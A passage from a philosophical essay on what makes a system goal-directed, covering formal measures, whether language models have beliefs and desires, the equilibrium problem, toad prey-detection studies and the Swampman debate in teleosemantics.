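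The tie is a problem because the searching mouse seems to have a goal. The tern raises the same problem, because once its breeding ground has gone, nothing it does can get it there, and its flight scores zero for reaching it. An observer could instead score the tern on how close it gets to where the ground used to be, or include earlier years in which the ground still existed. Similarly, the searcher and the wanderer would get different scores if some trials included cheese. But the score would then describe a pattern across many occasions, not what the animal is doing on this one.

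Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They doubt that there is a general way to tell such goals apart without defining each one precisely, which would be impractical outside toy examples.

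The third difficulty is that agents interact, whereas the formula treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment with known probabilities. Two mice in the grid, for example, might each smell the cheese and take account of where the other goes. If mouse A heads away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while A may be trying to work out the same thing about B. The causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use cannot contain such loops. Game theory can handle some of them, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the observer has to assume in advance whether the mice are competing or cooperating.

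#### Better and worse models

The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a model even though some models are better than others. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to a passing train, but once we have chosen, the car's motion determines the answer.

The same is true of the mouse that finds the cheese 75 per cent of the time. Suppose one observer thinks it wants cheese and another thinks it wants to go right. The cheese is on each side equally often, so the mouse goes right half the time. The second hypothesis therefore scores zero and the first scores 0.13. The observers chose the hypotheses, but the mouse's behaviour determined which one did better.

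This also helps with the question of how specific a goal is. "Any cheese" and "this piece of cheese" predict the same behaviour until someone swaps the piece for another. The measure can sometimes detect a narrower goal without such a swap. In a small simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. The score for reaching the target halved, from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, its score stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy always headed for the nearest squares, so a goal of reaching just those squares predicted it better than a goal of reaching any part of the target.

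The two mice show that goal-directedness can be hard to calculate, but something can be hard to calculate and still be objective, as the weather is. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a failure to measure something may show only that the model is inadequate.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument still holds in one respect, which is that two attributions might predict equally well in every circumstance anyone could test. Dennett accepted that there would then be no further fact about which was right. This makes some questions about goals unanswerable, but some answers are still better than others. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings, so the remaining disagreement is fairly small.

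### What a language model wants

A language model such as ChatGPT is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the physical and design stances are of little use to people who talk to a language model. Someone who wants the model's help with a problem gains little from knowing that it consists of network layers running on graphics cards.

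The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to these systems in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On the view they consider, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the half of this idea that concerns beliefs. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. For a medical case, the questions included how likely a patient was to have kidney disease and whether to order a test, given how bad different mistakes would be. They then tried to sum up each model's view of a case in a single number, its degree of belief, and used that number to predict the model's answers to questions they had held back.

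One number could encode any behaviour without limits on how to read it. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the chance of taking an action to move steadily in one direction as the degree of belief rose. This deals with Wilder's worry about bizarre beliefs. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the most capable models, the method also worked well in a field that the researchers had not used to fit it, as expected if it had found a real pattern.

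The evidence about desires is weaker, because many of the questions told the model which costs or payoffs to use, so the goal came from the researchers. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* also argues that anything that works by predicting the next word is bound to have intransitive preferences. For example, it might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This would rule out desires only if they required perfect rationality. The definition requires only that the predictions are good enough, and people's choices are inconsistent too.

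Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that representationalists look for inner states that play the role of beliefs and desires, in addition to good predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine language models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. They allow that even a Roomba robot vacuum may meet some of the conditions for representation to some degree, but think that language models meet them to a higher degree.

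It is also unclear what "ChatGPT" refers to when we ask what it wants, since the same model behaves very differently across a huge number of conversations. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman do not think we can adequately predict the model as a whole by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Goldstein and Lederman look for something we can predict well by attributing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system up too finely.

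Beckmann and Butlin argue that one strong candidate for what has the goals is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Another is a persona, a character with stable traits that the model adopts. A model might play a patient tutor in one conversation and a swindler in another. On either proposal, the tutor may want the student to understand algebra and the swindler may want the victim's money, while the model itself wants neither.

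## How a goal differs from an equilibrium, and how it can be missed

Suppose someone drops a marble into a shallow bowl of thick syrup. Gravity pulls the marble towards the bottom with a force roughly proportional to its distance *x* from the centre, and the syrup resists with a force roughly proportional to the marble's speed. In thick syrup these forces almost cancel, so the marble's speed is proportional to its distance from the centre. With syrup of the right thickness, and with *x* in centimetres, the marble moves at this rate per second:

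dx/dt = −0.5x

This is the equation for the heated room, with *x* in place of the error T − 20. A marble that starts six centimetres from its resting point is 2.2 centimetres away after two seconds and 0.3 after six. A room that starts six degrees too cold is 2.2 degrees too cold after two hours and 0.3 after six. Tilting the bowl a little has the same effect as opening a window, because both move the resting point. Someone who saw only the equations couldn't tell which of them described a thermostat.

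In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau (1992) uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the task of excluding systems like the marble. It is mainly a problem for the attractor view. The selected-effect view excludes the marble, since marbles roll downhill whether or not doing so helped earlier marbles. But Nagel admitted that nearly every process that returns to an equilibrium has plasticity and persistence. He didn't want to say that all these processes have goals, because then the concept wouldn't distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a faulty system would have the wrong goal. For example, if diseased kidneys held the blood at 80 per cent water, 80 per cent would be their goal.

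Bedau objects to the proposal that a stable system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it settles. He argues that there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest no one. And caring where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal.

### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent. This means that, within limits, each variable could have any value at a given moment, whatever the values of the others. In the bowl, the marble's position fixes the force that pushes it back, so these two are not independent. But Nagel did not make clear which variables the requirement covers, and Bedau works through six versions:

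1. At least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes the marble, but not a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature. Nor does it exclude a pendulum hanging from a drifting balloon, where gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Neither of these has a goal, and most real pendulums are at least as complicated.
2. At least two independent forces must restore the system. The kidneys and the muscles both correct the blood's water content, whereas only gravity brings back the rubber and balloon pendulums. But if someone puts a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob, gravity and magnetism both bring it back, and it still has no goal.
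3. The restoring forces must also be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the kidneys and muscles too, because each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other.
4. The disturbance must be independent of the response. This excludes all the pendulums, but in a healthy body the response matches the disturbance as well.
5. The disturbance must be independent of the response, apart from any match that the system itself produces. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If an engineer unhitches it, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. Bedau replies that the marble depends on the structure of its system too, since nothing brings it back once the bowl is smashed.
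6. The causal link between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with an absurd machine in which pendulums hang from one another in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers its electromagnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls its temperature. It is very complicated and has no more of a goal than a simple pendulum.

The last two replies are weaker than the others. The traffic on the bridge changes the length of a rubber band but does not respond to how far the bob has swung, so it is the wrong kind of complication. If a sensor measured the swing and adjusted the electromagnet to bring the bob to rest, the pendulum would work much like a thermostat, and many people would say that its goal was to stop the bob. The governor also differs from the bowl because an engineer can disconnect it from the engine without damaging either.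 The bowl has no part that detects the marble's position separately from pushing it back.

Nagel may have been close to a real difference, which is that in a regulator one part registers the deviation and another corrects it. Anyone turning this into a definition would have to say what "registers" means without relying on functions or representations. Bedau could also reply that a sensor might form by accident where it benefited nobody.

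### Bedau's appeal to value

That reply would follow from Bedau's own diagnosis that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl is of no value to anything. Bedau tests this with two cases in which the marble rolls exactly as before but its movement has value. In one, an animal's sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. In the other, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how steady it is. In both cases, the marble has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

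On this account, something is good for a thing only if that thing has interests that don't depend on what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant because it makes the plant better off. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool, which cannot be better or worse off. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal. The condition is also slightly loose, because it may be enough that someone intended the system to be useful.

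The balance organ example doesn't show whether the marble gains a goal because it benefits the animal or because it becomes part of a larger feedback loop. The animal benefits from the marble, but its muscles also respond to the marble's position. Bedau anticipates this objection and points out that a marble and bowl could be part of a complicated solar system without acquiring a goal. But nothing in the solar system responds to the marble's position, so that example doesn't show whether feedback without benefit would be enough.

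A better test would be a feedback loop that has no value. Suppose a working thermostat forms by accident in an abandoned building and holds an empty room at 20 degrees. On Bedau's view, it has no goal. If a tenant moves in and enjoys the warmth, the thermostat can acquire a goal, though its mechanism hasn't changed. People who think the thermostat was already aiming at 20 degrees will reject Bedau's value condition, and I doubt intuition alone can settle the disagreement.

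The condition is a problem for anyone who wants to explain goals in purely descriptive terms, as Bedau acknowledges. He replies that the value isn't moral value, and that whether water makes a plant healthier is a fact people can investigate. He also allows that values might be projections, in which case goals would be projections too. But a naturalistic account of goals would need a naturalistic account of what is good for an organism. One old approach explains what is good for a thing by its natural end, which would make the explanation circular. Bedau thinks two concepts can clarify each other even if each helps to define the other. That may be so, but such definitions would not explain goals using only facts that don't already involve goals.

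### Does a goal need energy?

Heylighen's condition avoids appealing to value by requiring a goal to be far from equilibrium. The marble needs no energy to stay at the bottom of the bowl, so it has no goal. Busseniers and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sailing boat. Unlike a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, the boat can zigzag against the wind to reach a place the wind would never have taken it.

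The condition includes some systems that seem no more goal-directed than the marble. A table-tennis ball will float above a hairdryer that points upwards, and it returns to its place if nudged. It meets the condition because it stays up only while the dryer supplies energy, but hovering doesn't seem to be its goal. The condition may also exclude systems that do have goals. When it is 20 degrees outside, a room at 20 degrees is at equilibrium with its surroundings, yet the thermostat's goal has presumably not disappeared. A defender could reply that the thermostat would use energy if the weather changed, but then the goal depends on what the system would do rather than on its current state.

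The Lenia study by Cool and colleagues raises the opposite worry, that the condition excludes too much, because Lenia has no energy variable. When the researchers blocked part of the simulated grid, Lenia's rule ignored the blocked cells and gave the visible ones more weight, so a blocked cell counted as neither empty nor full.

They ran two experiments on four moving patterns. In the first, they placed each pattern in the middle of each of ten environments with blocked regions of different shapes, started it in each of 360 directions and ran it for 2,000 steps. In the second, they blocked a three-by-three square of cells at every active point on each pattern's body, one point at a time.

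| Pattern | Near larger blocked regions | With a small blocked square on its body |
|---|---|---|
| O2u | Turned away, most effectively when it approached at an angle | Died if the square was in the middle of its front edge or in its core, and turned sharply at some nearby points |
| K4s | Often followed the edge and then left in a new direction, or changed shape and came back the way it had come | Turned or reversed when the square was near its front, and died at a few points behind these |
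| K6s | Often travelled along the edge | Never died, but sometimes changed form or grew out of control |
| S1s | Died on contact | Died at most points along its front |

A square on the left or right side of a pattern usually made it turn toward the opposite side. Cool and colleagues explain that patterns can turn because Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, so nothing brings a pattern back to its old heading. This symmetry allows a pattern to turn but doesn't ensure that it turns the right way. S1s could also have faced any direction, but disturbances to its front usually killed it before it could turn. The study covers only four patterns and one kind of disturbance, and nobody can yet predict from a rule whether its patterns will avoid blocked regions.

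Lenia patterns reach the same shape from many starting states and compensate for damage, which are the signs of goal-directedness that Heylighen derived from attractors. The computer uses electricity, but it does the same calculations for an empty grid, so these signs can occur without anything in the system that corresponds to energy. This doesn't refute the energy condition, because its defenders can deny that Lenia patterns have goals. But Cool and colleagues note that Heylighen justifies the condition by the intuition that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl isn't goal-directed. Intuitions about Lenia are much less clear, so the energy condition needs further argument to settle such cases.

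### Terminal states and target states

García-Valdecasas and Deacon call the point where a process ends, if left to run its course, a terminal state, because no further change in the same direction can happen spontaneously. Sugar in tea spreads until it is evenly mixed, frozen food on a kitchen table warms to room temperature, and a marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom.

A target state is one that a system reaches because that state benefits something. Reaching it takes work that changes what would otherwise have happened, as when someone lifts a book from the floor to a shelf. A target state can also be the equilibrium that the system would have reached anyway. Sugar eventually dissolves in tea without stirring, but stirring still has a purpose because it is work done to make the sugar dissolve faster. According to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, a hurricane has no target state because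 it uses up the energy differences that drive it and does nothing to counter its own decline.

Requiring work would not be enough to exclude the ball above the hairdryer, since the dryer does work against gravity to keep it there. The ball is excluded because hovering does it no good. García-Valdecasas and Deacon's account therefore depends on benefit as much as Bedau's does, but they also try to explain where benefit comes from. An organism has to keep working to avoid falling apart, and its tendency to do this work survives only if the work succeeds. In their view, this makes outcomes good or bad for the organism, whatever any observer thinks.

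This is a more promising source of value than an observer's interests, and it explains why the bath whirlpool has none. But the earlier doubt about whether persisting is good for an autogen applies here too.

### Goals by degrees

Flint's measures avoid the problem by treating the difference as one of degree. The marble is an optimizing system with very little robustness, and a falcon is one with a lot. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the search for a formal definition, takes a similar approach. It counts simple attractors as optimizers but calls them boring, and suggests that agents are the interesting kind.

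A concept of goal-directedness could apply to almost everything and still be useful if it came in degrees, though Nagel worried that such a broad concept would be superfluous. Every object around us has mass, and the concept of mass is useful because objects differ in how much they have. A graded concept would also explain why people hesitate over thermostats but not over marbles or falcons.

The right scale for goal-directedness is hard to find. If we measured only the size of the disturbances a system can withstand, a marble in a deep steel bowl would count as more goal-directed than a moth, because it can take knocks that would kill the moth. Flint also counts the kinds of disturbance a system can handle, and here the moth does better, because it can fly around an obstacle that would stop the marble. But until someone decides how to weigh size against variety, the graded view gives a clear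 ranking only when one system does better on every measure. That seems to me a smaller problem than making goals depend on value, though the graded view also means accepting that the marble has a little of the goal-directedness that the falcon has.

### If a goal is wherever a system ends up

*Defining optimization* also mentions that goals become trivial if whatever a system did counts as exactly what it was aiming for. No system could miss a goal of this kind. Busseniers and colleagues come close to this when they adopt the slogan that a system's purpose is what it does, although they also require the system to hold its direction in varied circumstances. Babcock and McShea (2022) argue that the possibility of failure is part of what "try" means. They say that a lion would not need to try if lions always caught the gazelle.

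Barandiaran and Rama object that if goals were simply attractors, a system could never fail to reach its goal, because every state in which a system ends up is an attractor. The primary goal of all organisms would then be to die, since they all end up dead.

The conclusion about death is fairly easy to avoid. A corpse is not far from equilibrium in the way a living body is, so death fails Heylighen's test. Death also fits Flint's definition badly, because the definition requires a small target set and there are vastly more ways to arrange a bird's molecules into a dead bird than into a living one. An attractor theorist can say that a bird dies when a disturbance pushes it out of its basin.

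The same reply doesn't help with a system that was never in the right basin. Suppose the machine that steers towards a light overshoots because it always turns by 2.2 times its error. If it points 10 degrees to the left of the light, it turns 22 degrees to the right and is then 12 degrees too far right. Its next errors are 14.4 degrees to the left and 17.3 degrees to the right. Pointing at the light is an equilibrium, since a machine with no error would not turn, but it isn't an attractor, because even the smallest error grows. Yet the machine still seems to be steering towards the light. If its engineer changed the multiplier to 0.8, the errors would shrink and pointing at the light would become an attractor. But this seems only to make the machine better at reaching a goal it already had, so it would be odd to say that the change gave it the goal.

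### The cat at the mousehole

One way to try to identify the goal of behaviour that fails is to look at similar behaviour that succeeded. But cats have caught both mice and birds after crouching, so these past successes don't settle what Scheffler's cat is waiting for at the empty mousehole.

The obvious repair is to say that the crouch is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse had one appeared, adjusting to its movements as necessary. This proposal contains no reference to intentions or goals, and Tugby thinks that something like it is probably the best hope for a system-property theory. However, the same kind of analysis faces counterexamples when applied to dispositions such as fragility, and Tugby shows that they also apply here.

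- **The goal disappears when it matters.** Suppose that the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so the "would have caught it" claim is false, though the cat is in fact waiting for a mouse. The philosopher C. B. Martin had used an electric wire in the same way. The wire is live, but a device cuts the power as soon as anything touches it.
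- **Something outside gets in the way.** One can avoid the salmon by adding that the cat keeps the relevant features of its mind and body for long enough. But consider a bird of prey, an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, that aims to kill but regularly only wounds. Tugby suggests that strange shadows might be disorienting it. The bird itself stays the same throughout, and still it wouldn't kill.
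- **The test finds goals that aren't there.** If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone for that too. But it wasn't crouching at the hole in order to get cream.

Woodfield considered adding that there must be no obstacles. Tugby replies that nobody could list every possible obstacle, and that defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome reduces the analysis to the trivial claim that the outcome happens unless something prevents it. On that definition, gravity and the sides of the bowl could count as obstacles to the marble's climbing out. The marble would climb out without them, so climbing out could wrongly count as its goal.

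A looser version might require only that the cat would catch a mouse in a suitable proportion of the cases where one appeared. Tugby considers a similar proposal one of the more promising for dispositions, though it has problems. The looser version would account for the salmon, because that is a rare interruption, but not for a bird that nearly always fails.

Tugby doesn't claim to have shown that no such analysis could work. He suggests taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that explains what a system would do but can't be reduced to facts about what it would do. For anyone who hopes to naturalise goals, this may be giving up too soon. Philosophers have no agreed definition of "fragile" either, but a materials scientist can still explain what makes a particular glass fragile. In the same way, a biologist might explain what makes a cat wait for mice without a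 formula that covers every imaginable interruption.

### Two standards of failure

The selected-effect view explains a goal by past successes, so it doesn't rely on claims about what would have happened. Ehring's bird strikes as it does because earlier strikes of this kind killed prey and fed the birds that made them. Its strike is therefore for killing, even if this bird has never killed anything and never will. Shadows and salmon don't change what the strike is for. Because the view requires past successes, it can't explain the overshooting machine if the machine came together by chance.

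Barandiaran and Rama find the standard for error in the animal's present organisation. When someone reaches for a fridge handle, the arm movement depends on the legs holding the body up and on the body having moved far enough forward. An error is a failure of coordination among such movements, or between them and the goal they serve. What the animal does after an error also helps show whether it is still pursuing the goal. A person who knocks on a door again is still trying to get an answer, because it often takes several knocks. A soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun is no longer responding to the results.

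The two accounts can conflict over Ehring's bird. If it chases its wounded prey and strikes again, it can count as trying to kill on both accounts. But suppose it always flies off after the first wound and never changes its method. On the selected-effect view, its strike is still for killing and still fails. By Barandiaran and Rama's conditions, its behaviour no longer looks directed at a kill. I think both verdicts could be correct, because the first is about the strike's function and the second is about the bird's goal, and these can differ, as they do in plankton.

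Self-maintenance gives the clearest standard of failure when failing destroys the system, as when an autogen's parts scatter before a new shell can close around them. The standard is much vaguer for a cat that misses a mouse and lives to catch another. The selected-effect view treats both cases the same way.

Barandiaran and Rama compare a tern that flies to a lost breeding ground to a musician who keeps training to perform in a concert hall that no longer exists. But the tern does reach the right spot on the coast, so its flight failed only if its goal was a place to nest rather than the spot itself. Its next move would help show which goal it had, since a bird that wanted only to be at that spot would have no reason to look for another beach.

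## Which goal a system has, and whether its history decides

A tern that flies to its lost breeding ground might be trying to reach that particular spot, or any place where it can nest. Philosophers have argued about questions like this mainly using the examples of frogs and toads. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues wrote in 1959, in a passage quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, that a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. In the wild, such things are often edible, so the frog's goal might be to catch food, or flies, or just small, dark, moving things.

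The debate usually concerns the signal in the frog's brain that triggers the snap. The candidates differ over when that signal is mistaken.

| What triggers the signal | If it means "food" | If it means "fly" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A lead pellet rolling past | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
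| An electrode, with nothing in view | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks a theory of content has a problem if it allows several answers about what a signal represents where science and common sense allow only one. The selected-effect view seems to have this problem with the frog's signal, as it did with thirst, because selection favoured the signal for a chain of effects. The signal responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and eating them kept it alive. A theory needs a further rule to pick out one link in this chain.

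### Food or small dark things

Millikan's rule starts from the consumer of the signal, here the motor mechanisms that shoot out the frog's tongue. Their function is to feed the frog. In the past they did this when the signal coincided with food, and whether the food was dark or was a fly made no difference to the frog's nutrition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says that, on Millikan's theory, the signal's content is "there is frog food here now".

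Neander's rule starts from the producer of the signal, the frog's visual system. Selection can favour a visual system for responding to something only if the system can respond to it. If someone removed all the nourishment from a fly without changing how it looked or moved, the frog's eyes and brain would react as before. So the visual system's function is to respond to small, dark, moving things rather than to nourishment, and its signal represents things of that kind.

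The light that reaches the frog's eye also causes the signal, so Neander needs a second condition to rule out the signal representing light. On this condition, the signal represents the object because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Critics have questioned whether this condition fits with the rest of Neander's theory.

Both rules have awkward results. Snapping at a fly didn't help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was standing nearby, so Millikan's rule seems to give the content "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information that specific. But if most flies are healthy, a small, dark, moving thing is nearly as good a sign of healthy food as it is of food. The reply also makes the content depend partly on what the producer can detect, which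 brings Millikan closer to Neander.

On Neander's rule, a frog that swallows a lead pellet has perceived it correctly, so the rule allows for less error than many philosophers expected. It still allows for some, because frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, which are not small, dark specks.

Other philosophers have tried to avoid the choice. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", because being a fly explains why smallness, darkness and nourishment so often go together. Dennett doesn't think a frog's signal needs one exact content. A more recent defence of this position compares the frog's case to ordinary vagueness. There may be no fact about exactly how few hairs make someone bald, but some people are clearly bald.

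### The prey-dummy experiments

Neander tried to settle the matter with research on the common toad, which hunts in much the same way as a frog. The research began in the early 1960s, and Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, summarises it. A toad sat in a small glass cylinder while a black cardboard shape circled it at a constant speed against a white background. The experimenters counted how often the toad turned towards the shape in a fixed period, such as a minute. They varied the shape in three ways:

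- **Longer in the direction of movement.** Toads turned towards longer strips more often, up to a limit.
- **Longer across the direction of movement.** Toads turned less often as the strip got taller, and soon almost never.
- **Longer both ways, so that the shape stayed square.** Toads turned towards small squares and avoided large ones.

The laboratory called a strip moving lengthwise a "worm" and the same strip moving broadside an "antiworm". A horizontal strip is a worm if it moves sideways and an antiworm if it moves up or down. The toads distinguished the two, so they were responding to how the strip was aligned with its movement, not to its shape alone. Young toads make the distinction once they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught any prey, which suggests that it depends more on evolution than on what each toad has learned.

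Ewert also looked for the signal in the brain. Midbrain cells called T5.2 show the same preferences as the toad's behaviour, while cells in its retina don't. When a worm-like strip moved past a freely moving toad, a T5.2 cell fired faster and faster, and shortly after its peak the toad began to turn. An antiworm produced one or two impulses and the toad sat still. In a toad that wasn't ready to hunt, the cells responded weakly, but still more to the worm than to the antiworm.

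Two interventions support a causal role for these cells. When the researchers destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits T5.2 cells, both the cells and the toad stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms. When they electrically stimulated the layer that contains the cells, the toad began to hunt with no prey in view.

*The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (Egan 2022) holds that this evidence should end the debate among teleosemanticists in Neander's favour. T5.2 cells respond to moving worm-like shapes, and "toad food" is only a loose description of these. For example, *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) notes that a distasteful red earthworm triggers the cells and the toad tries to catch it. *How Frogs See the World* (Schulte) argues on similar grounds that Millikan's theory gives the frog's signal the wrong content, because the theory wrongly includes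 being food and leaves out being small, dark and moving.

The experiments count against "fly", at least for toads. Toads hunt beetles, worms and millipedes, so a signal that meant "fly" would be false before many of their successful meals. "Food" is harder to exclude, because Millikan never held that nourishment triggers the signal. She and Neander can therefore predict the same reaction to each piece of cardboard. They disagree about whether the toad is making a mistake, and counting how often it turns toward the cardboard can't settle that.

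Ewert's terms don't settle the question either. He calls T5.2 cells "prey detectors" instead of "worm detectors", but he defines prey by what toads try to catch, which includes cardboard, so the name doesn't clearly favour Millikan.

#### Two contents for two explanations

Collier argues that the signal has both contents, "worm-like" and "prey". On his account, a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, and T5.2 cells have the function of varying with worm-like shapes and, by doing so, with prey. "Worm-like" explains how the toad's visual circuit works, and "prey" explains why the toad hunts. In Collier's example, someone looks at a barometer and then picks up an umbrella. The barometer caused the person to pick up the umbrella, but we understand why only when we know that the person expected rain.

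Artiga might count this as the problem a theory should avoid. For goals, though, the division is reasonable, because an animal can detect one thing in order to get another. Someone who wants a taxi may watch for a lit sign on a car roof without wanting a lit sign. Neander's rule is about what perception represents, so the goal of the toad's snap can still be food. A toad that eats cardboard would then have perceived it correctly but missed its goal.

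Egan agrees with Neander about what the cells respond to but denies that selection plays any part in the explanation. Researchers had to find out what makes T5.2 cells fire, and what the firing does, before anyone could say what the cells were selected for. By then they had already explained how the toad recognises prey. Egan thinks that calling the firing a representation is just a convenient way of describing its causal role.

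This seems right about how the toad's circuit works, though it doesn't explain why toads have a circuit that favours strips moving lengthwise. That presumably depends on what their ancestors ate. But Egan's argument raises a broader doubt about historical accounts. A toad with the same circuit and no ancestors would hunt in exactly the same way, so it is unclear why only the toad with ancestors should have a goal.

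### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a case in 1987, with himself in place of the toad. Lightning strikes a swamp and by sheer chance produces an exact copy of Davidson, molecule for molecule. Swampman walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing unusual. The argument against historical accounts runs as follows:

1. When Swampman forms, he is physically identical to Davidson and behaves just as Davidson would.
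2. So if Davidson wants a glass of water, Swampman wants one too.
3. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no state of his brain has a function that comes from selection or learning.
4. Therefore, wanting water can't consist in having a state with such a function.

Defenders of historical accounts accept the third step, so most of the argument is about the second. Consciousness makes that step harder to deny. If experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman has the same sensation of red as Davidson. It then presumably seems to Swampman that something is red, and that state is already about something. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present state of the body. Neander and Papineau answer instead that a being could be conscious without having any states that are about things.

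#### Accepting the result

Millikan and Neander hold that Swampman wants nothing, however strange that sounds. They compare the intuition that he has desires to the idea, which someone in 1700 might have had, that there could be water without H2O. That was impossible, because water is H2O. In the same way, if desires are by nature states with a certain history, a Swampman with desires only seems possible. Neander adds that anything as intricate as an eye has always come from design or selection, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing.

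Biology has categories that depend on history. An animal that formed by chance would not be any animal's offspring, even if it were physically identical to a cow's calf. But nobody expects to predict how a calf will behave just from the fact that it is a cow's offspring. We do predict behaviour from desires, and we could predict that Swampman will go to the tap by supposing that he wants water. Millikan can say that describing Swampman as wanting water is only a useful way of talking. She then needs another explanation of why he goes to the tap, and that explanation would seem to work just as well for Davidson.

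#### A theory of actual desires

Papineau allows that Swampman might have desires but denies that this matters, because he takes teleosemantics to be a theory of what desires are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte replies that the theory was supposed to explain what it is to have a desire. If Swampman could want water without a history of selection, then such a history isn't what makes Davidson's state a desire for water, even if all actual desires have one.

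Other critics point to actual cases that resemble Swampman. The mutant bacterium that can suddenly digest a new sugar might be a modest example. Such cases make it risky to rely on there being no Swampmen.

#### Dropping history

On the other positions, Swampman can have functions or goals without a history. On the constraint view, his heart has a function from its first beat because it helps maintain the body that keeps it beating. On the attractor view, he has the goal of staying near 37 degrees as soon as his body would respond to cold by shivering. On the attribution view, he has goals because we can predict his behavior by attributing them to him.

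Some teleosemanticists have also tried to keep functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Suppose Davidson's pineal gland is damaged, so Swampman's is too. Secreting melatonin would be good for Swampman, so on Nanay's theory his gland has that function and is failing to perform it. But secreting an antidote to snake venom might also help someone who lives in a swamp, and that is surely not the gland's function. Nanay therefore has to limit which possibilities count. A historical account easily excludes the antidote, because no ancestor's gland produced any.

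In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that theories that base content on the past have trouble explaining how a state can have one definite content and still misrepresent. He proposes a forward-looking theory instead.

#### Demski on two kinds of optimisation

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski (2025) defends the broader version of teleosemantics, on which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect. Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if an optimiser, such as evolution or a person, shaped it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict it well by assuming that it serves some purpose, however it came about. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start, although no optimiser shaped them.

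One problem with the structural sense is that it seems to give meaning to chance patterns. The universe contains so much gas that, somewhere, atoms will briefly form the pattern "1+1=2". Assuming that gas writes messages would not help anyone predict its behaviour in general, but Demski thinks this probably doesn't rule out meaning here, because the assumption does very well for that patch of gas at that moment. We have a reason to require history if we want to say that the pattern means nothing, but a reason not to if we want to say that Swampman has thoughts. Demski regards this as more of a choice than a dilemma, and draws no firm conclusion.

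But the gas and Swampman differ in a way that doesn't depend on their past. If a few of the atoms drift, nothing puts them back, whereas Swampman can, from the first moment, look again if he misreads a sign. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's discussion, similarly argues that the gas contains no mechanism that produces the message or responds to it, while Swampman's brain contains both. So we can deny that the gas means anything without requiring that anything meaningful have a history.

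Demski also suggests a way for Swampman to acquire a history quickly. His thoughts might mean nothing at first, but his brain, acting as the optimiser, soon starts to correct them as he looks around.

### Shea's compromise

The philosopher Nicholas Shea reached a similar answer in 2018, in a theory that keeps history but requires much less of it. Shea's central idea is a task function, which is an outcome that meets two conditions:

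1. **The system produces the outcome robustly.** It does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
2. **Some process has stabilised the outcome.** This can be natural selection, individual learning, or the outcome's contribution to the survival of the system itself. Shea also allows a designer's intentions to take the place of stabilisation.

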